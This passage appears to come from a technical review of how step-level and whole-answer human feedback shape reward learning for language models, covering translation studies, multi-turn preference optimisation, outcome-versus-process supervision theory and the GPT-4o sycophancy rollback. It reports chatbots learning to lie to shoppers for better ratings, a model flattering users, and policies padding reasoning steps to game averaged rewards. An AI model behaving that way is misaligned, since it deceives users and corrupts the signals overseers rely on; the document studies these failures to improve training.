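Many goals that a Markov reward can't express exactly have a close substitute that it can express. In the work-and-play example, always working is worth 3.00, or 94% of the best plan's value, and a policy will learn to do it if only work is rewarded. Most of the harm in that example came from replanning every day with inconsistent values. Modelling cycles has also brought only modest gains. For example, the correction by Huang and colleagues improved one small language model's results on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for preference models, by 1.23%.

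But an approximate reward depends on which comparisons people happened to make. In the version of the essay example where J beats K by 2, K beats L by 2 and L beats J by 1, the fitted scores rank J first and L last if each pair is compared equally often. If people compare L with J three times as often as each other pair, and each pair's error is weighted by its number of comparisons, the ranking becomes L, K, J. People's judgements are the same, but a policy trained on the scores would now write L, which previously ranked last. Munos and colleagues make the same point about reward models in general, and expect models that compare two answers directly to depend less on how developers choose the pairs.

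Cycles may also matter more as a policy improves. Jiang and colleagues imagine diners who can't agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. Scores fitted to their judgements are reliable only for comparisons between the groups. Training on these scores will move a policy from the first group to the second, but further training will optimise for a ranking within the second group that the diners don't share.

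## Do people's local and overall judgements agree?

The harm from an approximate reward depends on how often people's local and overall judgements really conflict. Measuring this requires asking people about the same material at more than one scale. Few studies have done this, and most of those also changed something else, such as who judged, how much they could see or how the question was put.

### Sentences and whole articles

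In 2018, Hassan and colleagues claimed their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. Bilingual crowd workers had scored single sentences, and the average scores for the system's and the professionals' translations didn't differ significantly. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that the workers had seen too little text to notice a difference.

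They gave the same translations to eight professional translators, who compared the human and machine versions of whole articles and of single sentences. The articles averaged about eight sentences. Four translators saw the Chinese source and chose the version closer to its meaning. The other four saw only the English and chose the better text. The table gives the share of ratings for each answer, calculated from the published counts.

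| Question | Unit | Human better | Machine better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer in meaning | Sentence | 41% | 50% | 9% |
| Closer in meaning | Article | 52% | 37% | 11% |
| Better English | Sentence | 51% | 32% | 17% |
| Better English | Article | 50% | 22% | 29% |

On meaning, the judges slightly preferred the machine translations of sentences, by a margin that could be chance, but preferred the human translations of articles. Leaving out ties, the share of ratings favouring the human translation rose from 46% for sentences to 58% for articles. If the ratings were independent, a change that large would arise by chance a little over 1% of the time. The change for English, from 62% to 69%, would arise about 16% of the time. The real uncertainty is larger, because several translators judged each article. They also agreed with each other only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.13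 and 0.32.

In one article about a new app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". The sentence judgements missed this because nobody who reads a single sentence can notice that the name changes. A reward that scores each sentence separately can't account for this kind of consistency, or for consistent British or American spelling. Here, adding up the sentence verdicts on meaning would have favoured the machine.

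But the translators who judged articles also had more information. If translators had marked each sentence with the whole article in view, they might have caught the changing name. The experiment therefore supports showing judges the context at least as much as it supports asking them about the whole article.

Missing context can also make a judge too harsh. *FINEST* (2026) had a language model mark errors in answers on sensitive topics, and five of the paper's authors reviewed the marks. The model marked too many logical errors, often by objecting to a problem in one passage that the answer resolved elsewhere. The reviewers called 80.2% of the feedback acceptable, including these excessive marks.

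### Ratings and rankings of the same answers

Local and overall judgements also usually differ in form, with people marking individual sentences but comparing whole answers. If the form alone changes the verdict, some apparent conflicts between scales come from the form of the judgement rather than its scale.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether the form of feedback affects judgements of whole answers. One group of 13 online workers rated single answers from 1 to 7, and another group of 13 compared the same answers in pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers then checked whether the higher-rated answer in each of 500 pairs was also the preferred one. The two methods gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs. In 45%, one method gave a tie and the other a winner, and in the remaining 14% they gave opposite winners.

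Some of this disagreement probably arose because different people did the rating and the ranking, and people disagree even when they answer the same question. Bansal and colleagues compared one worker's choices with the majority of three others, counting half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Agreement between the ratings and rankings, counted the same way, is 63%, so changing the question lowered agreement no more than changing the person did. However, the ratings and rankings each combined three people's judgements, which should have made them steadier than one worker's choices, so the form of the question may still have had an effect.

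Some of the workers' explanations suggest that they weighed different qualities when ranking answers than when rating them. For one pair, those who ranked the answers preferred the more detailed one and found the other dull. Those who rated the answers separately marked the detailed one down for being dense and not following the instructions. In a further test, workers saw both answers together and rated each from 1 to 7. These ratings conflicted with the separate ratings in 58% of 500 comparisons, even though both used the same scale.

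The form of feedback also affected which system looked best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on rankings, both from GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers by the language model Alpaca-7B. When people compared the chosen answers with those of a reference model, the ranking-trained reward model raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained one raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points respectively. A developer who trains and tests with the same form of feedback may therefore overestimate the improvement.

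### Marks on parts and overall preference

*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. A person and an AI system each identified ableist sentences, explained the problem and suggested corrections. Participants agreed with the two annotators to a similar degree on all three tasks when they judged individual sentences. When asked which annotator they preferred overall, 43.9% chose the AI, 23.4% chose the person and 32.7% had no preference. The percentages and the reported test statistic imply about 107 participants.

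The researchers suggest that the AI's annotations were clearer, better formatted or easier to read as a set. If so, the overall question measured qualities that the sentence questions did not. A reward built only from the sentence scores would rate the two annotators equally, however many people gave scores.

Local criteria can also predict overall choices well. For *SpeechCritic* (2026), people compared recordings of speech on five separate qualities and overall. Adding up the votes on the five qualities with equal weights predicted the majority's overall choice at least as well as a model with a separate weight for each quality, which was right 92.1% of the time. The equal-weight total was right in 82.6% of 293 English–Spanish comparisons, where annotators agreed less with each other. The benchmark leaves out pairs without a clear overall majority, which makes prediction easier. Each judgement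 also covered a whole recording, so the result doesn't show that marks on short stretches of speech would predict overall preference.

*JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares scoring against a list of criteria with choosing the better of two outputs, warns that widely spread total scores don't prove that the criteria separate good work from bad. It therefore also compared scores on each criterion across outputs of different quality.

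Several datasets contain human judgements at two scales, but their instructions encourage the two to agree. CH-Wang and colleagues asked their annotators to think about the spans they had highlighted before choosing the better answer. In *InterMT* (2025), a dataset of conversations with text and images, workers rated each turn on four qualities and the whole conversation on five, then stated a preference based on the combined scores. These procedures probably make people more careful, but someone who has just highlighted three faults in an answer may be reluctant to prefer it. The data therefore can't show how often spontaneous judgements at the two scales would conflict.

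### One turn or the whole conversation

Someone judging a single turn of a conversation doesn't know what the other person will do next. Shani, Lang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that this makes turn-by-turn preferences unreliable, for example when a rater has to choose between a direct answer and a clarifying question without seeing the user's reply.

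Studies with people support part of this argument. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) compared ratings given after every chatbot reply with ratings given at the end of the conversation. Rating each reply drew attention to small differences and showed how quality changed during the conversation, while rating at the end better captured qualities of the conversation as a whole. Each method worked in some cases and failed in others, so the researchers suggested looking for ways to combine them.

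Shani and colleagues instead trained only on comparisons of whole conversations. Their method, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), extends the approach of Nash-MD to several turns. The current policy holds two conversations from the same starting point, and a preference model compares them. MTPO then has to work out how much each reply contributed. It gives a reply $y$, made when the conversation so far is $x$, the value

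$$Q(x,y)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal P(\text{finished conversation}\succ\pi)-\beta\sum_{h}\mathrm{KL}_h\;\Big|\;x,y\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal P$ is the chance that the finished conversation beats one that the current policy $\pi$ holds from the start. The sum is the usual drift penalty over the remaining turns. The update makes replies with high values more likely:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta\eta}\;\pi(y\mid x)^{1-\beta\eta}\;e^{\eta\,Q(x,y)},$$

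where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to answer directly or ask a question. Conversations in which it asks win 60% of the time, and those in which it answers directly win 40%. With $\eta=1$ and no drift penalty, one update raises the probability of asking from 50% to 55%.

The rival conversation starts from the beginning, not from $x$. A car dealer who opened with a very high price therefore has to do better than conversations with other openings, not just better than other ways of continuing from that price. Shani and colleagues proved that MTPO approaches the Nash equilibrium, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as 1 over the number of updates. The proof assumes that the algorithm calculates $Q$ exactly and updates each situation separately. In practice, they trained a value model to estimate the chance of winning at each turn and used it to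 calculate advantages.

The experiment used simulated lessons in which a teacher model explains a topic to a student model with its own preferred way of learning. The judge was the language model Gemini Ultra, so the results are not direct evidence about human raters. Ordinary RLHF trained on whole lessons beat RLHF trained on single turns in 54.8% of comparisons using a 770-million-parameter model and 82% using a 3-billion-parameter one. The best version of MTPO beat RLHF trained on whole lessons in 71.2% and 86.1% of comparisons, respectively. The whole-lesson methods had an advantage because the judge chose the better whole lesson in the final comparison, which is the same kind of judgement they had trained on.

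In one single-turn baseline, Shani and colleagues continued the lesson to the end from each of two alternative replies and had the judge compare the results. RLHF trained on these labels did no better than RLHF whose judge had to guess each reply's effect, winning 48.5% of comparisons between the two. The researchers suggest that such labels become outdated because they reflect what follows a reply under the old policy, and the policy changes during training. Knowing the outcome may therefore not be enough if the judgements are never refreshed.

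MTPO also did well when an exact reward existed. In a car-selling simulation, it learned from preferences calculated from sale prices and reached an average price score of 57.1, close to the 58.4 of a policy trained directly on the price. When MTPO and RLHF both learned from a fixed set of preferences, MTPO scored 58.6 and RLHF scored 53.2.

### Before and after the consequences

The clearest human evidence on how timing affects ratings comes from a shopping experiment in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It tested whether a rating given straight after a conversation predicts how people feel once they learn the result. Each of the 200 participants had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. A chatbot could see the features of three products, but participants had to ask about them. Each participant decided whether to buy, rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, learned whether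 the purchase met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again. Buyers could then return the product.

Half the shoppers talked to a model trained on immediate feedback, and the rest to one trained with Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), in which the judge sees a simulated outcome before giving feedback.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
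| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A decision's value was −1 for a purchase that failed the requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable option. The two models' first ratings hardly differ, so a developer who collected only those would think the models equally good. For the model trained on immediate feedback, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between first ratings and the value of people's decisions. Shoppers who didn't buy learned nothing new before their second rating, so the fall from 3.74 to 2.65 probably understates how disappointed the buyers were.

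Liang and colleagues explain the gap by noting that people who rate advice before seeing the outcome judge it by what they expect to happen, and the chatbot can change those expectations. Suppose it falsely says a television has 8K resolution, and the shopper is 90% sure this is true. If a suitable television is worth 1 and an unsuitable one is worth −1, the purchase looks worth $0.9\times 1-0.1\times 1=0.8$. An honest chatbot would say that no product qualifies, and the shopper would buy nothing, which is worth 0. The lie therefore gets the higher immediate rating. After the outcome, the lie is worth −1 and honesty is still worth 0. The outcome can be simulated, and even an inaccurate simulation gives the chatbot no reason to lie, provided the simulator doesn't base the outcome on what the chatbot told the shopper.

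People took part only in testing the finished models. During training, a larger language model played both the shopper and the judge. In those simulations, satisfaction kept rising under immediate feedback while the real value of the decisions fell. Training rewarded behaviour that earned high ratings before the result was known, which widened the gap between the two judgements. How much they disagree therefore depends partly on the policy being judged. If immediate and later ratings agree before training, a developer can't assume they will still agree afterwards.

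The result also raises a concern about methods such as TAMER and MONA, which rely on the judge to foresee where a step leads. The shoppers couldn't foresee this because the chatbot controlled what they knew. Luck, which can make good advice look bad afterwards, played little part in this experiment because the chatbot usually knew whether a product qualified.

### The GPT-4o update

A similar conflict may have affected ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation.

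The update combined several changes, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose, for example, that the primary signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering reply 0.7 higher and another change scores it 0.4 higher. Either change alone leaves the honest reply ahead, but together they put the flattering reply ahead by 0.1.

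OpenAI's checks before release also gave conflicting results. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. The user test's measures included thumbs ratings and direct preferences, so it shared some of the weaknesses of the new reward. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its forum, OpenAI said the update focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

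OpenAI's account is good evidence of what the company did and what it believed soon afterwards. The company combined several human signals, saw favourable user feedback, and then judged the result bad enough to withdraw. The account can't establish how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, gave no weights, and reported no experiment that removed one change at a time. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says that OpenAI gave heavier weights to user satisfaction, but the company said only that it had added a signal and that the changes together had weakened the primary signal. *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the case, argues that thumbs ratings and user tests will always tend to reward sycophancy. The shopping experiment is consistent with this claim, but one incident with several possible causes can't establish it.

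### Noise, criteria and horizons

Of these cases, only the shopping experiment isolates the effect of the time horizon, because the same person rated the same conversation on the same scale before and after learning the outcome. The GPT-4o case probably also involved different horizons, but the users and expert testers were different people who may have wanted different things from the model.

Different criteria best explain the disagreement in the study of ableist language, where readability seems to have affected the overall choice but not the sentence scores. Judging by the workers' comments about detail, different criteria may also explain some of the conflicts between ratings and rankings. Judges can also disagree for this reason about a right answer reached by faulty reasoning, if one marks the reasoning and another marks only the result.

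The translation experiment doesn't fit any of the three causes well. The translators answered the same question about sentences and articles, and no later events were involved, but they saw more of the text when they judged articles. Unlike a difference in criteria, this kind of conflict is easy to fix by showing the whole text to the person who marks its parts.

Noise is the hardest cause to measure, because it requires asking the same people the same question again. Suppose a rater who judges the same pairs of answers twice gives the same verdict 80% of the time, both when going by sentence marks and when judging overall. If the two kinds of verdict rest on the same opinion and differ only through random slips, they will also match about 80% of the time. A match of only 60% would mean that the scales really do conflict. Wu and colleagues measured agreement between annotators on both error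 marks and overall preferences, but that doesn't show how consistent each annotator is, since two annotators can also disagree because they hold different opinions.

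## Does finer feedback make learning easier?

Even if sentence marks and overall verdicts agree completely, developers still have to decide whether the marks are worth collecting. Finer feedback could reduce the number of labels people must supply, reduce the number of training steps, make final answers more accurate, or improve the reasoning behind them. These gains don't always occur together. For example, a policy can learn faster without ending up more accurate, or get more answers right while its reasoning still contains many mistakes.

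### Two views of a single score

On one view, a single score for a whole run gives the learner too little information. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that a learner with only outcome labels can judge whether a step was right only by its effect on outcomes. Suppose a correct step raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%. The learner would need about 800 runs with the step and 800 without it for the difference to reach two standard errors, whereas one reliable label on the step would show directly that it was correct.

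GRPO also learns nothing from a prompt when every sampled answer gets the same score. When each of $G$ answers is right with probability $p$, this happens with probability

$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

With eight answers per prompt, the probability that all of them fail is below 1% for a problem the policy solves half the time, and 85% for one it solves 2% of the time. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) measured how often all the sampled answers failed. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this happened on 45.6% of problems from the MATH dataset before training and on 39.9% after one pass through the data. On a harder set, DAPO-MATH, the share fell only from 82.9% to 78.2%. A 7-billion-parameter model did little better, ending at 39.3% and 77.5%. Sampling 64 answers would reduce the probability that all of them fail on the 2% problem to 27%, but it uses more computation.

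The opposing view is that overall scores lose little if the learner sees enough different runs. Similarly, a shopper who keeps only the totals from receipts can still work out the price of each item. If bread and milk cost 3, bread and eggs cost 5, and milk and eggs cost 4, then bread costs 2, milk 1 and eggs 3. If two items always appear together, the totals can't separate their prices, but someone who always buys both only needs the combined price.

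### What one total per episode costs

Theorists usually measure the cost of learning by *regret*, the reward a learner loses during training because it doesn't yet follow the best policy. This differs from the regret of a single segment in models of human preference. Over $N$ episodes it is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(N)=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big(V^*-V^{\pi_k}\big),$$

where $V^*$ is the expected return of the best policy and $V^{\pi_k}$ that of the policy used in episode $k$. If the best policy earns 10 per episode and the learner earns 6, 8 and 9, its regret is 7. Most of the bounds below grow with $\sqrt N$, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero, and halving it takes four times as many episodes.

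Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, studied a learner that sees which actions it took but receives only the sum of their rewards. It estimates the reward of each action by least squares, much as the shopper works out prices. The bounds below omit constants and logarithms. $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $S$ the number of situations, and $n$ the number of situation-action pairs. The "dynamics" are the rules by which actions lead to new situations.

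| Feedback | Dynamics | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| A reward for every step | Unknown | $H\sqrt{nN}$ |
| One total per episode | Known | $nH\sqrt N$ |
| One total per episode | Unknown | $\sqrt S\,(nH)^{3/2}\sqrt N$ |

The last bound assumes that $n$ is at least $H$. Every row has one factor of $H$ because a longer episode has more reward to lose. With unknown dynamics, receiving only totals adds another $\sqrt H$, a moderate penalty for longer episodes. The numbers of situations and actions matter more. With 10 situations, four actions in each and 20 steps, the second bound is about six times the first and the third is nearly 570 times the first. These ratios compare guarantees, and the actual losses may be much closer.

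Later work narrowed the gap. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) improved the bound for known dynamics by a factor of $\sqrt H$. It also studied dividing each episode into $m$ equal segments and giving the learner the total reward for each. Using more segments hardly helped, and the paper's lower bounds show that the best achievable regret doesn't depend on $m$. *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (2025) considers rewards that can change from one episode to the next in the worst possible way. With known dynamics, its bound for one total per episode matches the best known bound for policy optimization with step-by-step feedback.

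These results rely on algorithms that explore deliberately by trying actions whose rewards are still uncertain. Efroni and colleagues note that when exploration is hard, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with $H$ for a plain policy-gradient method, which pushes every action in an episode up or down according to the total. PPO and GRPO are policy-gradient methods, so the bounds don't show that they would learn well from totals.

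### When the score is a thumbs-up

People rarely report an exact sum of rewards. If they give only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, splitting an episode into segments can help a lot. In the model of Du and colleagues, the chance of a thumbs-up is $\sigma$ of the segment's total reward. If each step of a 20-step run is worth 1, the total is 20 and the chance of a thumbs-down is about 2 in a billion. If two consecutive steps are worth nothing instead, the total is 18 and the chance of a thumbs-down is still about 15 in a billion, so the learner would almost never see a difference. If people rate every two steps separately and the two worthless steps are rated together, that pair gets a thumbs-up 50% of the time and each of the others 88% of the time.

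Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extended this work to tasks with too many situations to list, where rewards depend on known features of each situation and action. For known dynamics, they proved that some tasks force a regret proportional to at least

$$e^{H r_{\max}/(2m)}\sqrt m,$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for a step. For 20 steps and $r_{\max}=1$, this gives:

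| Thumbs per episode | Steps per thumb | Factor in the regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 22,026 |
| 2 | 10 | 210 |
| 5 | 4 | 17 |
| 10 | 2 | 8.6 |
| 20 | 1 | 7.4 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few cuts. Giving five thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings per episode instead of one requires five times as many labels but reduces the factor more than 1,300-fold. Liu and colleagues also analysed letting the algorithm choose where to cut each episode. They found no substantial benefit over equal segments, though they didn't account for the possibility that people may find natural units, such as a whole sentence or parking manoeuvre, easier to judge.

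The exponential gain depends on how people choose between thumbs-up and thumbs-down. If the rewards were small enough to keep every run's total between −1 and 1, the chance of a thumbs-up would always lie between 27% and 73%, and a single rating would stay informative. Ratings may also stay informative if raters compare a run with what they expected, as the virtual dog's trainers did.

Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, proved that a learner can manage with one binary label per episode. They don't assume that the label depends on a sum of step rewards. It can depend on any known features of the whole run, so it could cover consistent spelling, for example. With $d$ features, the main part of their regret bound is

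$$\Big[H\sqrt{(H+S)n}+H^2+\sqrt{\kappa d}\,\big(d^3+B^{3/2}\big)\Big]\sqrt N.$$

$B$ limits how certain success or failure can be by keeping the log-odds of success between $-B$ and $B$. Because of the flat part of the sigmoid, the factor $\kappa$ can be as large as $e^B$, so for $B=10$ its square root can reach 148. For long episodes, the bound grows with $H^2$. The algorithm may be too slow to run in practice because it has to search over policies that depend on everything done so far. A faster version needs features that add up over steps and actions that can explore every feature, and its regret grows somewhat faster with $N$.

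### Grades at the end of an episode

A grade from 0 to 4 carries more information than a thumb. Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, analyse this kind of feedback. Their "levels" are grades for a complete episode, not judgements at several scales. Each of $L$ grades has its own weight vector $w_i$, and a run with features $\phi$ gets grade $i$ with probability

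$$\frac{e^{w_i\cdot\phi}}{\sum_{j=0}^{L-1}e^{w_j\cdot\phi}}.$$

The algorithm fits the weights to past grades and chooses the policy with the highest expected grade, with an allowance for uncertainty. Apart from logarithms and constants, the main term of the regret bound is $L\,e^{8B}\sqrt N/\lambda$, where $B$ again limits the size of the weights and $\lambda$ measures how much the observed runs vary in the direction where they vary least. Episode length doesn't appear explicitly, partly because Elahi and colleagues assume known dynamics and features of bounded size. Longer episodes could still raise the bound by reducing $\lambda$.

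The theorem requires $\lambda$ to be above zero, which is impossible as the model stands. Adding the same vector to every $w_i$ changes no probability, so there is always a direction in which the grades provide no information. Fixing one $w_i$ at zero would remove this ambiguity. Even then, an upper bound for grades couldn't show that learning from grades is faster than learning from thumbs, since the algorithm for thumbs might do better than its own bound.

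### When outcome labels are enough

Developers often train on a fixed set of runs that an earlier policy produced. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask whether step labels on such data have a real statistical advantage over outcome labels. Their method fits a reward for each step so that the sums match the observed totals, then fills in the missing step rewards and runs any algorithm that needs them. If $J(\pi)$ is the true expected return of a policy and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the return that the fitted rewards predict, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

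$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)\big|\;\lesssim\;H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{|D|}}.$$

$|D|$ is the number of labelled runs, $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, and $C(\pi)$ measures how well the data cover the policy. If coverage stays the same, doubling the number of steps $H$ requires at most eight times as many labelled runs for the same guarantee. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome labels are no harder to learn from than step labels, up to polynomial factors in $H$.

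This is surprising because errors on individual steps can cancel out in the total. A fitted reward that is 0.3 too high on one step and 0.3 too low on another still gives the right sum. The proof relies on runs that pass through the same situation. Suppose two beginnings lead to a situation, two endings follow it, and all four combinations occur in the data. If every total is right, the error on each ending must cancel the error on both beginnings, so the two beginnings have the same error. The fitted reward will therefore also give the right total for a new policy that combines these parts differently.

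The coverage number $C(\pi)$ is the largest ratio, over all situations and actions, of how often the new policy takes an action in a situation to how often the old policy does. In a 20-step task with two options per step, where the situation is just the step number, an old policy that chose at random took each better option in half its runs. A new policy that always takes the better option therefore has $C=2$. Its complete run appears only once in about a million old runs, so a guarantee that needed coverage of complete runs would be nearly useless.

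But for a language model, the situation is usually the whole text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same situation, and covering the last situation means covering the entire answer. In the 20-step example, $C$ rises from 2 to about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for token-level training with DPO. Their guarantee is much stronger for tasks such as robotics, where different histories can lead to the same position. Step labels face the same coverage problem in text, so this doesn't prove that they are better. In practice, neural networks generalise between similar texts, which $C$ doesn't reflect, and the drift penalty keeps the new policy close to the old one.

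Jia and colleagues extend the result to Bradley-Terry comparisons, with an extra factor of $V e^{2V}$ in the error, where $V$ is the largest possible total reward. This factor is about 7 for $V=1$ and 110,000 for $V=5$. In all versions, the true reward must be among the candidates and the outcome score must be the sum of the step rewards.

### Exploration and labels from rollouts

The equivalence is less secure when the learner collects its own data. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, found an algorithm that needs only about $H$ times as many episodes with outcome rewards as with step rewards, if some fixed distribution covers every policy well. Without that condition, the gap can be exponential even when episodes are short. They constructed two-step tasks with $d$ reward parameters in which step rewards require about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes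 to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, while outcome rewards require at least $e^{cd}$ episodes, for some constant $c$, to come within 0.1.

Their algorithm also fits the rewards and values together. Fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it is closer to ordinary RLHF, but it can fail in the worst case because the policy gets stuck collecting data that wouldn't correct the reward model.

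If developers can run a policy from any step, they can label steps without asking people. They complete the run several times from that step and record how often it succeeds, which takes more computation. Jia and colleagues proved that using a step's advantage under any policy as the reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The same isn't true of the step's expected return, or *Q-value*. In one of their examples, the policy that maximises total Q-value falls short of the best policy by at least a third of the largest possible return. A sum of Q-values counts the same future success at every step, so a ten-step route to a door can score higher than a five-step one.

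### Early experiments with step labels

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on final answers with feedback on each reasoning step, using school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with the right answer, how often the reasoning contained an error. Training on final answers alone gave similar final-answer error to training on steps and needed fewer labels. Getting the reasoning right required step-level feedback or a learned reward model that imitated it. Their best system reduced final-answer error from the previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%, and reasoning error from 14.0% to 3.4%.

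The equivalence theorem is consistent with this because it concerns the total reward. A final-answer check gives a right answer full marks even when two mistakes in the working cancel out, so more outcome labels of this kind can't teach a policy to avoid such mistakes.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used the harder MATH dataset and collected PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human step labels. They used their reward models only to choose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, not to train a policy by reinforcement learning. Choosing with the model trained on steps gave the right answer for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the model trained on outcomes and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. These figures measure final-answer accuracy, not the quality of the reasoning.

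The two reward models had also learned from different sets of solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large step-trained model replaced the human labellers. It supplied either step labels or overall labels for the same solutions, and the step labels worked better at every amount of data. Both methods used the same number of solutions, but each step-labelled solution carried more information.

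### Comparisons at similar cost

How much extra work step labels take depends on whether a person or a program would otherwise judge the whole solution. Lightman and colleagues asked labellers to mark each solution only up to its first mistake, which adds little work for someone who has to read the solution anyway. But when a program can check the final answer, as in most mathematics datasets, step labels take far more work because outcome labels need almost none.

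For ordinary text, Wu and colleagues and CH-Wang and colleagues compared finer and coarser feedback while keeping human labelling time nearly equal. Finer feedback led to better-liked answers in both experiments, but the margin could be due to chance in Wu's and was only just larger than chance would explain in CH-Wang's. These results suggest that finer feedback improves overall quality modestly at most for a given amount of human work.

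There is clearer evidence that finer feedback speeds up training. Sentence rewards reduced toxicity faster, and PURE reached the accuracy of outcome-only training in about 30% of the steps on MATH-500. That saves computation unless scoring the reasoning makes each training step more than 3.3 times as long. But PURE also needed human step labels for its process reward model, and without an outcome reward it brought no clear gain in average accuracy. The method in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* needed no extra labels. It also sped up learning on tool use, but final accuracy didn't change much.

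VeriGate offers stronger evidence of a gain in final accuracy. It uses ordinary GRPO when some sampled answers are right and others wrong. When all of them fail, it scores each step with a process reward model. It then credits each step with the sum of its own score and those of all later steps, compared with the average for that prompt. The policy can therefore still learn which failed attempts were more promising. Agrawal and colleagues report that average accuracy on six benchmarks rose by about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

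Those gains can't be credited to finer feedback alone. VeriGate's process reward models were trained separately, so they added knowledge that plain GRPO lacked, and running them takes extra computation. A stricter test would give the outcome-only policy the same amount of extra computation, for example to sample more answers to the problems it keeps failing.

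## What happens in training when step scores and outcomes disagree

Developers who pay for step scores usually have an outcome reward as well. The simplest way to use both is to add them, with a weight $w$ on the step marks $m_k$:

$$R=r_{\text{outcome}}+w\sum_k m_k.$$

In the example about three and a half hours, the wrong answer A and the right answer B both have marks that sum to 1, but A's outcome is −1 and B's is +1. With a weight of 0.5 on the marks, A scores −0.5 and B scores 1.5, so the outcome breaks the tie. But each true but unnecessary sentence added to A raises its score by 0.5. Four such sentences bring A's score up to 1.5, equal to B's, and a fifth raises it to 2. A smaller weight only means that A needs more padding to overtake B. At a weight of 0.1, it needs 21 added sentences.

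Averaging the marks keeps B ahead, but training with averaged marks has still gone wrong, for reasons that depend on how the algorithm counts steps and rescales rewards.

### Answers that grew and answers that shrank

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward model that judges each step and then the whole solution. They used no answer checker in training, so the step verdicts and the overall verdict came from the same reward model. One of their rewards was

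$$0.4\,\frac{k}{n}+0.6\,y,$$

where $k$ of the $n$ steps are correct, and $y$ is 1 if the reward model accepts the solution and 0 if it doesn't. The policy learned to split simple operations into many small steps, since padding raises an average too. On one problem about number bases, the policy wrote 19 steps after 80 rounds of training and 39 after 270, reaching the same right answer both times. Of the four reward rules that Rahman and colleagues tried, this one gave the lowest test accuracy.

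Another rule, Global Step-Reward, had the opposite effect. Without a penalty on the number of steps, the policy put its whole solution into a single step. The rule gives each step +1 or −1 divided by the number of steps in the solution. It then subtracts the average over all steps of all solutions to the problem, divides by the standard deviation, and credits each step with the sum of the resulting values from that step to the end. For example, if one entirely correct solution has a single step and another has nine, their step rewards are 1 and 1/9, and the average over all ten steps is 0.2. Before the division, the one-step solution totals $1-0.2=0.8$ and the nine-step solution totals $9\times(1/9-0.2)=-0.8$. PURE's variant that subtracts an average at every step collapsed for the same reason.

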